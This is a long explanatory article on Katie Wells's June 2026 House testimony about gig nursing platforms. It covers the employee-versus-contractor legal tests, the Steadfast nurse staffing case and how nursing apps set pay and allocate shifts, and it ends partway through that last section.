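# Katie Wells's June 2026 testimony to Congress on gig nursing platforms

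## The hearing of 9 June 2026 and what Wells told it

On 9 June 2026 Katie J. Wells, a geographer who studies work arranged through apps, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives about gig nursing platforms. These companies' apps offer nurses and nursing assistants single shifts at hospitals and nursing homes, often as independent contractors. The law treats independent contractors as running their own businesses, so most employment protections do not cover them. In her written statement, *On Call for America* (2026), Wells argued that the companies use opaque methods to set pay, shift business risks onto nurses, endanger patients and lobby states for looser rules.

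The hearing was about locum tenens providers, the doctors and advanced practice clinicians who temporarily fill gaps at hospitals and clinics, rather than gig nurses. The Workforce Protections subcommittee of the House Committee on Education and the Workforce held it under the title "On Call for America: Strengthening Access Through Locum Tenens Providers". The subcommittee's chair is Ryan Mackenzie, a Pennsylvania Republican, and its ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) is Ilhan Omar, a Minnesota Democrat.

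Mackenzie (2026), in *Opening Statement of Rep. Ryan Mackenzie (R-PA)*, described rural patients with one specialist within a hundred miles and said that recruiting a specialist takes 226 days on average. He recommended H.R. 8347, a bill that would make qualified locum tenens clinicians independent contractors under two federal labor laws. Omar opposed the bill. In the heading of her remarks on her website, she described the hearing as one "on Misclassifying Rural Health Care Providers". Misclassification means treating a worker as an independent contractor when the applicable legal test makes them an employee. Before Wells spoke, Omar (2026), in *Workforce Protections Ranking Member Omar Opening Remarks at Hearing*, also widened the subject from doctors to temporary health workers in general, saying that temporary nurses get the most difficult units and too little support.

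### Who does which job

Four groups of health workers come up in the testimony. Nursing assistants help patients wash, eat and move about. Registered nurses assess patients, give medication and carry out treatment. Advanced practice clinicians here are nurse practitioners, physician assistants and certified registered nurse anesthetists. They have further training and do some of the same work as doctors, such as diagnosing, prescribing or giving anesthesia. Doctors are physicians and surgeons. Wells spoke about nurses and nursing assistants, while the bill concerns doctors and advanced practice clinicians.

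*Unlocking Opportunity* (Wells, 2024) gives the example of Ashley, a 31-year-old certified nursing assistant in Pennsylvania who had worked for two years in hospitals and nursing homes through ShiftKey, one of the larger gig nursing platforms. For each shift she wanted, she bid an hourly rate against other workers, lowering it until she won. She paid ShiftKey $6 a shift, paid for her own drug tests and vaccines, and had no health insurance.

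A staffing agency supplies temporary health workers to facilities, and many states license or regulate such agencies. A registered nurse working for an agency might spend several weeks on one hospital ward while the agency bills the hospital and pays her wages. Having an app does not determine whether a company is a staffing agency or whether its nurses are contractors. Wells pointed out in 2024 that ShiftMed and Gale Healthcare Solutions let nurses pick shifts on a phone and also employ them.

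*Written Testimony* (Begay, 2026) gives the example of Christine Kramer, a locum tenens family doctor who regularly works on the Havasupai reservation in the Grand Canyon. Patients there live an eight-mile hike or a helicopter ride from the nearest road, and Kramer is often the only doctor on site. Few assignments can be so remote, so the example shows the practice in a favorable light. *Testimony of Jonathan Wolfson* (Wolfson, 2026) traces the practice to a 1970s program that brought rural doctors to the University of Utah for courses and found other doctors to care for their patients while they were away. It also cites an industry count of 55,872 locum tenens doctors in the United States in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2015.

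The pay gap between these workers is wide. *Locum Tenens, Independent Work, and Healthcare Access* (Palagashvili, 2026) gives median annual wages for May 2024 of $129,210 for nurse practitioners, $223,210 for nurse anesthetists and at least $239,200 for physicians and surgeons. These figures cover everyone in each occupation, not only locums. Still, someone who can expect to earn that much is in a very different bargaining position from Ashley.

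### The four witnesses

The House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' hearing page, *On Call for America* (2026), lists Wells with three other witnesses, all of whom argued for the bill.

Jonathan Wolfson is a visiting fellow at the Institute for the American Worker, where he writes in favor of independent contracting, and a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a think tank, where he works on the supply of health workers. He ran the Labor Department's policy office during the first Trump administration. Wolfson asked for a "safe harbor", a law guaranteeing that locum tenens clinicians count as contractors whichever party runs the department.

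Autumn Begay is senior corporate counsel at CHG Healthcare, a company that places locum tenens clinicians. She had the most direct commercial interest at the hearing, and she said openly that CHG supports the bill and wants the House to pass it. She also tried to separate the bill from the dispute over gig work, calling it a narrow measure that takes no side in that dispute.

Liya Palagashvili is a labor economist at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, and her testimony carries the usual notice that it does not represent the center's official position. She presented survey data on the occupations the bill covers and her own research on California, where she found that a strict law on contractor status had reduced self-employment without a matching rise in ordinary jobs.

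All four submitted written testimony. A House witness files a statement in advance, summarizes it aloud and then takes questions from members. When Wells and Palagashvili appeared before the same subcommittee in 2024, the chair limited each witness to five minutes, reminded them of their duty to give accurate information and left the record open for another 14 days (House Education and Workforce Committee, *Unlocking Opportunity*, 2024). The committee later publishes the statements with the transcript, and members, staff and lawyers can cite them for years. But nobody checks a statement's footnotes before it enters the record, and each member has only a few minutes to question the witness about it. Publication doesn't give a claim legal force or mean that the committee has found it to be true.

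Subcommittee members took no vote at the hearing and again allowed 14 days for further submissions, according to Citizen Portal's *House subcommittee hears competing views on HR 8347* (2026), an AI-written summary of the hearing video. *Rep. Owens' RURAL Healthcare Act Passes Committee Markup* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Burgess Owens, reports that the full committee advanced the bill on 21 July at a markup, the meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full House.

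### Wells, AI Now and the Instacart study

Wells earned a doctorate in geography at Syracuse University and held a postdoctoral position at Georgetown University from 2018 to 2024, according to her biography at the AI Now Institute. Her research is mostly qualitative. She interviews workers at length and follows what companies do in city halls and statehouses. She has testified to the Colorado legislature and the D.C. Council as well as to Congress, according to the Urban Studies Foundation's *Dr Katie Wells*.

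Wells is best known for her work on Uber. With Kafui Attoh and Declan Cullen she wrote *Disrupting D.C.* (2023), a book on how the company established itself in Washington. She describes one episode from that research in a footnote to her 2024 testimony. On a single day in 2012, Uber's customers sent the D.C. Council 50,000 emails and 37,000 tweets opposing regulation of the service, and the next day a price minimum and an accessibility requirement were dropped from the legislation. Wells has argued ever since that Uber perfected this way of lobbying in Washington and that other gig companies copied it. This argument led to her interest in the nursing platforms' state campaigns. In 2023 she also published a report with Isabella Stratta on the working conditions of food delivery workers in the city.

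In October 2024 Wells joined Groundwork Collaborative, which Fortune (2025) describes as a progressive advocacy group. The organization's director said on her arrival that her research would "make it clear" how companies use new technology to raise prices and squeeze workers (Groundwork Collaborative, 2024). The director stated this conclusion before the research was done, so readers may fairly want to see the methods, which are public for the study that followed.

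Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) is based on a test that Wells designed and Groundwork ran with Consumer Reports and the media organization More Perfect Union. In September 2025 the researchers had volunteers log on to Instacart, the grocery delivery app, at the same time, choose the same store, fill a cart with the same 18 to 20 items and send in screenshots of the prices. They did this for five stores. Of 437 participants, 193 sent in usable data. The app showed 74 percent of the items at more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Washington supermarket cost from $3.99 to $4.79, depending on the shopper. The total price of a basket varied by about 7 percent on average.

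The researchers then compared prices by shoppers' age, race, gender and income, and at some stores by how often they had used Instacart, and found no meaningful differences. They acknowledge that their volunteers were not a representative sample. The study is good evidence that Instacart showed different people different prices, but it doesn't support the idea that the company tailored each price to the person. The same distinction applies in nursing, between unequal pay for the same shift and pay tailored using personal data.

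On 22 December 2025, two weeks after the study's publication, Instacart ended the price tests. In a statement quoted in Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, the company conceded that the tests had "missed the mark for some customers". It kept the right to test discounts and promotions. Wells told Congress that the study had led to a public apology and to investigations by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the attorneys general of New York and California. The report of an FTC investigation comes from Reuters; the commission would not confirm one, though it said it was "disturbed" by what it had read. New York's attorney general wrote to the company with questions.

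Wells now works on health care at the AI Now Institute, a policy research institute founded in 2017. She described it to the subcommittee as independent, which is true in the sense that it relies on foundation grants and takes no money from corporate donors, including technology companies. But it openly aims to change the direction of the AI industry, which it criticizes for commercial surveillance, concentrated power and a lack of public accountability, so it is not neutral. Wells, like Begay and Wolfson, came to the hearing with a position.

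### From the 2024 testimony to the 2026 testimony

Wells had spoken to the subcommittee in the same room on 11 April 2024, when it was discussing portable benefits, such as health cover or paid leave that follows a worker from job to job. She told members that the gig companies' versions were too small to matter. Under a DoorDash pilot scheme, a driver who earned $2,000 in a month would get $80. She thought such schemes drew attention away from misclassification, and her main example of how misclassification affects workers was Ashley.

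During questioning, Kevin Kiley, the chair at the time, asked Wells whether she supported turning independent contractors into employees "against their will". She replied "absolutely" for gig workers, but added that there was no evidence it would be against their will and that workers could have both flexible shifts and legal protection. Kiley called this a "startling admission" in his closing remarks. Kristin Sharp, who heads an association of ride and delivery companies, countered that 77 percent of the people in a 10,000-person study preferred to be contractors. That figure came from the industry's own survey, and none of the companies Sharp named as members was a nursing platform. Wells also contradicted herself about ShiftMed, listing it among companies that treat workers unfairly just after praising it for following the rules.

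Wells repeated much of her 2024 testimony in 2026. She listed the protections that contractors lose in almost the same words and again described bidding as a "race to the bottom". She had also raised unequal pay in 2024, when she told the subcommittee that two gig workers could earn "vastly different amounts" for the same work at the same hour in the same place. In 2026 she applied this point to nurses in one hospital and omitted the word "vastly".

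Unlike her 2024 statement, Wells's 2026 testimony focused on nursing and discussed patient safety under its own heading. The earlier statement had not mentioned anyone's care. Her account of lobbying also moved from Uber to the nursing companies and their bills in particular states. Both changes drew on research published between the two statements. *Uber for Nursing* (Wells and Ustek Spilda, 2024) reported interviews with gig nurses, and a second report in April 2026, written with the employment law specialist Maya Pinto, covered the state campaigns.

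Wells also dropped Ashley, ShiftMed, Gale and the Mercy hospital system, which runs a scheduling app for nurses it employs. She had used them to show that a nurse can choose shifts by phone and still be an employee. The 2026 statement is weaker without them because it doesn't describe what should replace the platforms. Wells also makes no specific request of Congress in it and doesn't mention H.R. 8347. The words "locum tenens" appear only in the hearing's title.

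### The four claims

The 2026 statement is four pages long, footnotes included. It comes down to four claims:

1. Pay is opaque and uncertain. The platforms rely on algorithmic management, the use of software to allocate, price, schedule, monitor or rate work, and nurses learn little about how it operates. Two nurses can earn different amounts through one app for the same hour in the same hospital, and on some apps the nurse who offers the lowest rate wins the shift. Wells added that this "could also enable" what the legal scholar Veena Dubal calls algorithmic wage discrimination: paying workers differently for similar work by means of personal data and opaque software.

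2. Risk moves to the worker. As contractors, gig nurses go without a guaranteed minimum wage, overtime pay, workers' compensation, unemployment insurance and paid sick days. If a nurse falls ill or work dries up, the loss is hers.

3. Patients are in danger. Nurses arrive as strangers on a busy ward, with little supervision and nobody to ask for help, and patients see a different face each day. Some gig nurses told researchers that they had gone to work sick. Wells relied mainly on interviews here and gave no figures on patient outcomes.

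4. The companies seek to escape state oversight. Wells named five that have lobbied for laws treating them as something other than staffing agencies, and counted at least seventeen states where lawmakers have introduced such bills since 2022. The AI Now Institute (2026) put this claim first when it announced the testimony.

Wells presented all of this as evidence of what is at stake in "the misclassification of healthcare workers", but the harms have different causes. Software and bidding produce the unequal pay, while contractor status removes sick days and overtime pay. The problems on the ward arise because the nurse is new there, which can also be true of an agency nurse with full employee rights. Making every gig nurse an employee would therefore directly address the lack of sick days and overtime pay, but only partly address the unequal pay and the problems on the ward.

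The term "misclassification" also presupposes that gig nurses are legally employees. In 2024 Wells called Ashley "effectively an employee" and pointed to the control that gig companies keep over their workers. In 2026 she used "misclassification" in her introduction but did not apply a legal test to a gig nurse's working day. Her second claim shows companies withholding what they owe only if the nurses are legally employees. If they are contractors, it describes the ordinary terms of self-employment.

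## Employee or independent contractor: the legal tests and what depends on them

A nurse can be an employee under one law and an independent contractor under another, because American labor law has no single definition of either term. The protections that Wells listed come from separate federal and state statutes, several of which have their own tests. Anyone who says that gig nurses are misclassified therefore has to name the law and apply its test to the way the nurses work.

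### What a nurse loses as a contractor

The main federal law on pay is the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 (FLSA). It entitles employees to a minimum wage, now $7.25 an hour, and to one and a half times their regular rate for every hour over 40 in a week. Employers must also keep records of hours and wages, which help workers prove underpayment. Nursing assistants usually earn well over $7.25 and registered nurses several times as much, so overtime is the part of the act worth most to them. Some professionals, such as doctors, have no right to overtime even as employees, but nurses paid by the hour are entitled to it.

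The Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993 uses the same definition of employment, as the Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026) explains. It gives employees unpaid leave for illness or family care, continues their group health insurance and generally guarantees them the same or an equivalent job afterwards. But employees qualify only after a year and 1,250 hours with an employer of at least 50 people, so a nurse who picks up a shift every other weekend would not qualify even if she were classified as an employee.

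The National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) gives employees the right to form a union, bargain collectively and strike. Contractors have no such right, and they may breach antitrust law if they agree with each other on what to charge. The act also protects employees who compare their pay, whether or not they have a union. Wells complains that an app can pay two nurses differently for the same hour. The simplest way for nurses to discover the difference is to ask each other, but the NLRA does not protect a contractor if the company punishes her for asking.

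The other protections come mostly from the states. Unemployment insurance follows a federal framework, but states run it and fund the benefits mainly through taxes on employers. Workers' compensation, which is valuable in a job that involves lifting patients, pays for medical care and part of lost wages after an injury at work, whoever was at fault. Paid sick leave varies the most. No federal law generally requires private employers to provide it, and only a minority of states do. Employee status would therefore give a nurse the right to paid sick days only in some states, and elsewhere her employer would decide whether to offer them.

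Wells also listed health insurance and retirement benefits among the protections that contractors lose. Jobs commonly include these benefits, but the law does not guarantee them to every employee, so a nurse who became an employee of a platform might get neither. Larger employers face a tax penalty if they fail to offer health coverage to people who average 30 hours a week, and no federal law requires companies to set up a retirement plan.

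### A 48-hour week

Employment status can change a nurse's weekly pay. Suppose two nurses each work 48 hours in a week at $30 an hour, one as an employee with ordinary overtime and the other as a contractor. The employee earns $1,200 for the first 40 hours and $360 for the other eight, for a total of $1,560, while the contractor earns $1,440.

Payroll tax, which funds Social Security and Medicare, widens the gap. The employee pays 7.65 percent of her wages, about $119, and her employer pays the same amount. The contractor pays both halves, about $203, on a slightly reduced base. Before income tax, the employee has about $1,441 left and the contractor about $1,237. The contractor can deduct half of her payroll tax and her business expenses when she calculates her income tax, which narrows the gap slightly.

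To match the employee, the contractor would need about $35 an hour. A platform that pays that much more than a staffing agency makes up for the lost overtime and the extra tax, but not for the lack of insurance against injury or unemployment. If both nurses worked three 12-hour shifts, neither would qualify for ordinary overtime, and the gap would shrink from $204 to the $70 difference in payroll tax.

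The company might prefer contractors because they cost less. The employee costs $1,679 for the week, including the employer's share of payroll tax, and the contractor costs $1,440. The company saves $239 by using the contractor, before counting premiums for workers' compensation and unemployment insurance.

Overtime also depends on who the employer is. A nurse who works 24 hours in a week at each of two nursing homes normally gets no overtime if each home is a separate employer. If the platform that sent her to both is her employer, all 48 hours count together toward overtime. Hospitals and nursing homes can also agree with their employees to calculate overtime over 14 days instead of seven, paying it after eight hours in a day or 80 in the period.

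### The economic reality test

Congress defined "employ" in the FLSA to include "to suffer or permit to work". The Supreme Court has read those words as covering more people than the common law of employment. Under the resulting "economic reality" test, a worker is an employee if she depends economically on someone else's business for work, and a contractor if she is in business for herself.

The Department of Labor traces the test to a series of Supreme Court cases from 1944 to 1947. In one, the Court held that men who unloaded coal with simple tools were employees, while truck drivers who owned their trucks and hired their own helpers were contractors. In another, it held that meat boners in a slaughterhouse were employees. Their earnings depended on how fast they worked, but the Court considered this closer to piecework than to running an enterprise. In 1949 the department drew six factors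 from these two cases. It said none was decisive alone and warned that a written contract "does not always reflect the true situation".

The table applies the six factors to a nurse who picks her shifts in an app and then works under a nursing home's protocols.

| Factor | Facts that suggest an employee | Facts that suggest a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the work | The nursing home assigns her patients and tells her which procedures to follow | She decides when and where to work and can use several apps |
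| Opportunity for profit or loss | She mostly earns more by working longer | On some apps she can bid for a shift or wait for a better rate |
| Investment | The home provides the building, beds, drugs and equipment | She pays for her license, her uniform and sometimes her own drug tests |
| Permanence | She may work through one app for years | Each shift is a separate engagement |
| Skill and initiative | Her skill is clinical, and she uses it under direction | She arrives trained and licensed |
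| Place in the business | Nursing is the home's main service, and she works alongside its staff | The platform can argue that its own business is software |

On these facts she looks more like an employee, mainly because she has no business to manage. She can't send an assistant in her place, take on extra patients to increase her income or lose money on a bad investment. She can choose her shifts, but so can many employed nurses, including those who work through ShiftMed and Gale. A court might decide differently for someone who works full-time at a hospital and takes one shift a month through whichever of four apps pays best.

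The table also shows why platforms and facilities can each argue that the other may be the employer. The nursing home directs the care, while the platform controls access to shifts and usually handles payment. Courts can treat them as joint employers, which makes both liable for unpaid wages.

### The NLRA and the common law

Union rights depend on an older and narrower test. In 1944 the Supreme Court read the NLRA's definition of an employee broadly, but in 1947 Congress amended the act so that the ordinary common-law test would apply instead. Congress never made a similar change to the FLSA. A nurse could therefore win overtime pay and still have no legal right to bargain.

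Under the common-law test, the central question is who has the right to control how the worker does the job. Courts and the National Labor Relations Board also consider:

- whether she has a distinct occupation or business
- whether people usually do this kind of work under supervision
- how much skill it takes
- who supplies the tools and the place of work
- how long the relationship lasts
- whether she is paid by the hour or by the job
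- whether the work is part of the hirer's regular business
- what the two sides believed they were creating

The board made a worker's chance to act as an entrepreneur a central consideration in 2019, then gave it less weight in 2023.

The nurse in the example does ordinary nursing, is paid by the hour, uses the facility's equipment and works under its direction, all of which suggest that she is an employee. Her license, the short engagements and the contract she signed suggest that she is an independent contractor. There is a fairly strong case that the nursing home employs her. The case that the platform employs her is weaker under this test than under the FLSA, because nobody from the platform is on the ward to tell her how to do the work. But a union would probably find the platform the more useful employer to bargain with, since the nurses work at dozens of facilities and have only the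 platform in common.

### The ABC test

Some states have replaced these balancing exercises with the ABC test, which presumes that a worker is an employee. To rebut the presumption, the hirer must prove all three of these points:

- A: the worker is free from the hirer's control and direction, both in the contract and in practice
- B: the work is outside the usual course of the hirer's business
- C: the worker has an independently established trade or business of the same kind

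A nursing home would almost certainly fail on B, because it sells nursing care. It would have trouble with A as well. A platform has a stronger argument on B, since it can describe itself as a marketplace that only introduces nurses to facilities. That argument is weaker for a company that screens the nurses, handles their pay and takes a share of the payment for each shift. On C, a nurse with her own clients and insurance might qualify. A nursing assistant would be very unlikely to, because assistants generally work under a licensed nurse's supervision.

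Wolfson conceded a similar point about locum tenens doctors. He told the subcommittee it was "hard to imagine" these doctors passing the ABC test, since they and the businesses that hire them both deliver health care. California avoided this result for doctors by exempting them from its version of the test, but it did not exempt nurses.

A state may use different tests for different laws. Many states apply some form of the ABC test to unemployment insurance and a looser test to wages or workers' compensation. A nurse who loses her work could therefore receive unemployment benefits as an employee, even though state law gave her no right to overtime for that work.

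### The Labor Department's changing rule

The FLSA's definition of employment hasn't changed since 1938, but the Labor Department has changed its reading three times in six years. In January 2021, at the end of the first Trump administration, it published a rule with five factors. Two of them, control and the opportunity for profit or loss, were "core factors" that counted for more than skill, permanence and whether the work was part of an integrated unit of production. The Biden administration tried to withdraw the rule, but a federal court in Texas reinstated it.

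The Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Classification Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2024) replaced the earlier test, which gave two factors extra weight, with six unranked factors. The Department said in its published answers about the change that giving two factors extra weight in advance conflicted with longstanding case law. Businesses complained that they couldn't predict how anyone would weigh the six factors.

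On 1 May 2025, under the second Trump administration, the department told its investigators to stop applying the 2024 rule. According to Mercer's *2026 roundup employer resources on DOL’s proposed independent contractor rule* (2026), they returned to a 2008 fact sheet and a 2019 opinion letter. The letter was significant for platforms because it concerned a company whose app connected workers with customers, and the department had concluded that those workers were contractors. The department had not rescinded the 2024 rule, though, so workers could still cite it in their own lawsuits.

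In February 2026 the department proposed to rescind the 2024 rule and return to something close to the 2021 version. The proposal was still pending when Wells and Wolfson testified in June. The department announced the final rule on 19 November, and Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) lists a publication date of 23 November and an effective date of 22 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the rule is final but not yet in force.

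The new rule again has five factors, with control and the opportunity for profit or loss as the core ones. If both point to the same status, the department considers that status substantially likely to be correct. Randall (2026), in *DOL finalizes independent contractor rule, easing advisor classification fears*, also reports that the rule includes new examples about workers on digital platforms. By the department's count, 86.3 percent of some 16,500 public comments supported the change. Anyone can submit a comment and campaigns often organize them, so this figure doesn't measure support among workers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) welcomed the rule and said it would let employers hire contractors "with confidence".

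The change makes the answer less certain for the nurse in the table. In *How DOL Rule Would Preserve App-Based Contractor Work*, the lawyers Holecek, Kilberg and Kolesk (2026) point out that the proposal treated setting one's own schedule, choosing among jobs and working for competing platforms as signs of independence. Their firm, Gibson Dunn, has represented gig companies, so they have reason to emphasize this, but the description matches how many nursing apps work. The nurse would probably now count as a contractor on control, but she still looks like an employee on profit or loss if working longer hours is her main way to earn more. If the core factors split this way, the other three would matter, and her place on the ward alongside the permanent staff would be among the best evidence that she is an employee.

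The Department of Labor's web page on the final rule, *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), confirms that the rule does not change the tests in tax law or override state or local law. The rule also doesn't bind judges as a statute would, because since 2024 the Supreme Court has required federal courts to interpret unclear statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reasonable reading. Similarly, a state law classifying gig nurses as contractors wouldn't settle their status under the FLSA.

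Wolfson used this history to argue for a statute. He is right that the department's reading has changed with each administration, including in the November rule, which a future administration could reverse. But the instability he described is mostly disagreement about how to weigh the same few factors, and workers whose circumstances are clear-cut may get the same answer under every version.

### The Steadfast case

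Medical Staffing of America, a Virginia company that operated as Steadfast Medical Staffing, supplied nurses and nursing assistants to health facilities from 2015 and called them independent contractors. Its nurses had some of the same freedom as nurses on an app. On 17 July 2025 the federal Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit held, by two votes to one, that about 1,100 of the company's nurses and nursing assistants were employees under the FLSA.

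King's (2025) majority opinion in *Chavez-DeRemer v. Medical Staffing of America* describes how nurses worked through Steadfast. A nurse filled in an "application for employment" and then signed an "independent contractor" agreement. Steadfast paid for her background check, drug screening and tuberculosis test. It told nurses about open shifts by phone, text or email, and from 2021 mainly through an app. Nurses could accept or decline shifts and had no minimum number of hours. At the facility, a doctor generally directed the clinical work.

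In other respects the nurses had little independence. Steadfast set their hourly rates, and they could not negotiate with the facilities, so they could earn more only by working more hours. The agreement barred them from working for competitors without permission during the contract and for 12 months afterwards. A nurse who was ill or running late had to get approval from Steadfast rather than the facility. Steadfast could also discipline nurses for cancelling or declining shifts, working for a competitor or discussing their pay with coworkers, which makes them seem less free to turn down shifts than at first.

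Steadfast paid the ordinary rate even for hours over 40 a week. Competitors often paid overtime, so Steadfast could charge facilities less. When it commissioned its app, it declined a feature that would have tracked overtime hours. But it did provide workers' compensation insurance, so a nurse classified as a contractor can still have some of the protections on Wells's list.

Steadfast argued that it had acted in good faith. Its owner had consulted a lawyer, who thought the nurses were probably contractors. But the lawyer relied on what the owner told him, including her statement that Steadfast had never enforced its ban on working for competitors. He advised her to drop the ban and remove employment language from the application form, and she did neither. The Labor Department had already told Steadfast in early 2018 to treat the nurses as employees. Mid-Atlantic Health Law Topics' *Misclassifying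 Employees as Independent Contractors* puts the award at $4.8 million in overtime pay and $4.5 million in liquidated damages, which employers can avoid only by proving good faith.

The ruling did not depend on the Biden administration's rule. The department sued in May 2018, during President Trump's first administration, and the trial judge decided the case in 2022, two years before that rule. The court applied six factors, which the National Law Review describes as similar to the department's test. So a return to two core factors doesn't remove the precedent, and some of the main facts against Steadfast concerned those two factors.

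*Bench verdict upheld on appeal in nurse staffing agency lawsuit* (Delesline, 2025) suggested that the ruling might affect gig companies such as Uber and DoorDash. The ruling shows that nurses can choose their own shifts and still be employees, but it doesn't establish that every gig nurse is one. A platform that lets nurses bid on rates, places no limits on work for rivals and leaves discipline to the facility would have a better defense than Steadfast did. The decision binds federal courts only in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, and one of the three judges dissented.

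The facilities were not defendants, but the law firm Jackson Lewis advised health care businesses to protect themselves against claims that they are joint employers of the nurses an agency sends them. A nursing home that uses an app to avoid an employer's obligations therefore has reason to look closely at how the company behind the app treats its nurses.

### Patient safety and control

Wolfson raised an objection that applies to any test in which control matters. Hospitals have to check doctors' credentials, enforce infection-control procedures, review clinical work and require proper records. They may need someone at a particular hour because patients need care then. In his view, hospitals do much of what looks like an employer's control to meet patient-safety obligations, and the law should not punish them for it.

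He has a point that having to follow such rules does not by itself make someone an employee. A surgeon who rents time in an operating room also has to follow the hospital's hygiene rules, and that does not make her its employee. The Labor Department largely accepted this reasoning in its new rule. Randall reports that compliance with legal obligations does not count as control, and according to Holecek and colleagues, the proposal treated safety requirements and service standards the same way.

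The 2024 rule was less strict with hospitals than Wolfson's argument might suggest. Both versions disregarded steps that a business took solely to comply with a specific law, such as a hospital's enforcement of a federal privacy rule. Under the 2024 version, investigators could also count requirements that went further as evidence of control, such as a company's own quality standards or a nursing home's detailed instructions for carrying out a medication round.

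The objection is also weaker than it seems. Permanent nurses follow the same infection-control rules as temporary ones, so such rules don't help to show whether a nurse is an employee or a contractor. It makes sense to set them aside and examine the remaining facts. In the Steadfast case, those included fixed pay, a ban on working for competitors and discipline for talking about wages, none of which protects patients.

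If the protocols are set aside, the answer depends on the worker. A locum tenens anesthesiologist who negotiates her own fee with several hospitals has a reasonable claim to be in business for herself, but a nursing assistant who accepts whatever rate will get her the shift has a much weaker one. Under the ABC test, the objection would not help a hospital, because it would still have to show that treating patients was outside its usual business.

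### The economic case against strict tests

Economists who oppose strict tests argue that the tests can eliminate jobs instead of improving them. When the law makes contracting harder, a company can hire the same people as employees, as supporters want, but it can also hire fewer people, cut their hours or stop operating in the state. Which effect is larger is an empirical question. Some workers may also not want an employee's schedule, and others already have health insurance through a spouse or another job and would rather have cash than benefits.

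Palagashvili's main evidence comes from California, where Assembly Bill 5 (AB5) applied the ABC test to most occupations from January 2020. In a 2024 working paper, she and her coauthors found that self-employment in non-exempt occupations fell by 10.5 percent afterwards and overall employment by 4.4 percent. They found no robust rise in traditional jobs to offset the decline.

The researchers used a difference-in-differences comparison. They used a monthly government survey of households to track employment in the affected occupations in California before and after AB5, and compared it with the trend in states that had not adopted such a law. The trend in those states serves as an estimate of what would have happened in California without AB5, so the researchers attribute any additional fall in California to the law. This method is standard and far better than simply comparing California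 in 2019 with California in 2021, but it works only if nothing else caused employment in California to diverge from the other states at the same time.

The pandemic may have affected the results, because AB5 took effect about ten weeks before much of the economy closed, and California kept many restrictions longer than other states did. The group of workers AB5 covered also changed. In September 2020 the legislature exempted more occupations, and in November voters approved separate rules for app-based drivers. The survey is also an imperfect measure of contracting. Its self-employed category includes shop owners whom AB5 didn't affect, and some contractors describe themselves as employees.

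The size of the two estimates gives another reason for caution. If only self-employed people lost work, they would have to make up about 42 percent of workers in those occupations for a 10.5 percent drop in self-employment to reduce total employment by 4.4 percent. Nationally they are about one worker in ten. Either the affected occupations had unusually high self-employment or most of the lost jobs were ordinary ones, which AB5 didn't restrict. The two averages may weight occupations differently, which could explain part of the mismatch. But the comparison may also have picked up some of the pandemic's effect, which would show up as a large fall in ordinary employment.

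In her national research, Palagashvili reported that self-employment, overall employment and W-2 (payroll) employment fell in states that adopted ABC tests. She takes this to mean that strict rules can reduce the total amount of work. That could happen if companies use contractors and employees together and shrink when they lose one group. The declines could also have happened because those states were already on a different economic path.

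Her evidence on health care is even more limited. After AB5, the self-employed share of advanced practice clinicians fell in California and rose in the comparison states. She warned that the California sample was small and called the analysis preliminary. Comparing these clinicians with California's doctors would be a useful check, because the doctors went through the same pandemic but were exempt from the law. None of her health care figures covers registered nurses or nursing assistants.

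Supporters of strict tests put more weight on enforcement. *Misclassification*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favors stronger labor standards, states that as many as 10 to 30 percent of employers misclassify workers. That figure is a share of employers, not workers, and isn't specific to nursing. Enforcement under a flexible test can be slow. In the Steadfast case, the department began its investigation in 2017, and the appeals court ruled eight years later. Under an ABC test, Steadfast would have had to prove from the start that its nurses were running their own businesses.

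Job losses are also less likely in nursing than in many freelance occupations. A nursing home has to staff its night shift whether the nurse is a contractor or an employee, and agencies that employ their nurses already compete for the same shifts. If a company like Steadfast loses business because it has to pay overtime, some of that work will probably move to competitors that already pay it.

Some nurses could still be worse off as employees. An employer that has to pay time and a half for overtime may limit everyone to 40 hours a week. The nurse in the earlier example would then earn $1,200 and keep about $1,108 after payroll tax, compared with $1,237 for 48 hours as a contractor. She could look for another eight hours at the ordinary rate with a different agency. Whether she is better off depends on whether she wanted the protection more than the extra shift, and whether her employer would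 have allowed both.

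## How gig nursing platforms set pay and hand out shifts

In the 48-hour example, both nurses earned $30 an hour. But on a gig nursing platform, the rate can vary by day, facility and nurse, and the nurse often can't tell why. Wells compared the platforms to a "black box", but workers' accounts and the companies' own pages show much of how shifts get filled.

### From posting to payment

A nurse must agree to a background check and upload her license, vaccination records, and tuberculosis and drug test results before she can take a shift. Software screens the application and nobody interviews her, according to Wells and Ustek Spilda.

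When a facility has a gap in its schedule, a manager posts the shift and can attach conditions. Clipboard, also known as Clipboard Health, lets facilities ask for certifications or years of experience, set a quiz for workers to complete before they arrive, and bar a worker from future shifts there.

The facility pays the platform one price for each shift, and the nurse receives another. Nurses generally see only what they will receive, and some told Wells and Ustek Spilda that they wanted to know what the facility pays. A facility may choose the rate itself or use the one the software recommends. CareRev sells hospitals a tool called Smart Rates, and Wells, Pinto and Spilda quote the company's promise to recommend hourly rates "based on market demand and past performance". "Past performance" could mean how quickly similar shifts filled, which is ordinary market data, or how well individual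 nurses worked, in which case a nurse's own record could affect her pay.

The software also controls who sees the shift and when. Clipboard Health gives early access and personal invitations to nurses a facility has marked as favorites. ShiftMed shows shifts earlier to nurses with high reliability scores. Wells and colleagues report that two nurses in one city can enter the same preferences and still see different shifts at different rates.

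The nurse's next step depends on the app. On ShiftKey, she bids an hourly rate, and once a facility accepts it, the app cancels any of her other bids that conflict, according to the company. Sources differ on how Clipboard Health works. An undated page from the company says that nurses see every rate before booking and that shifts go to whoever books first. But Fortune (2026), summarizing AI Now's research, reported that Clipboard Health workers can bid and that the lowest bid wins, and Wells and Ustek Spilda published a screenshot of a Clipboard Health bid in 2024. Either the company has changed its method or it uses both.

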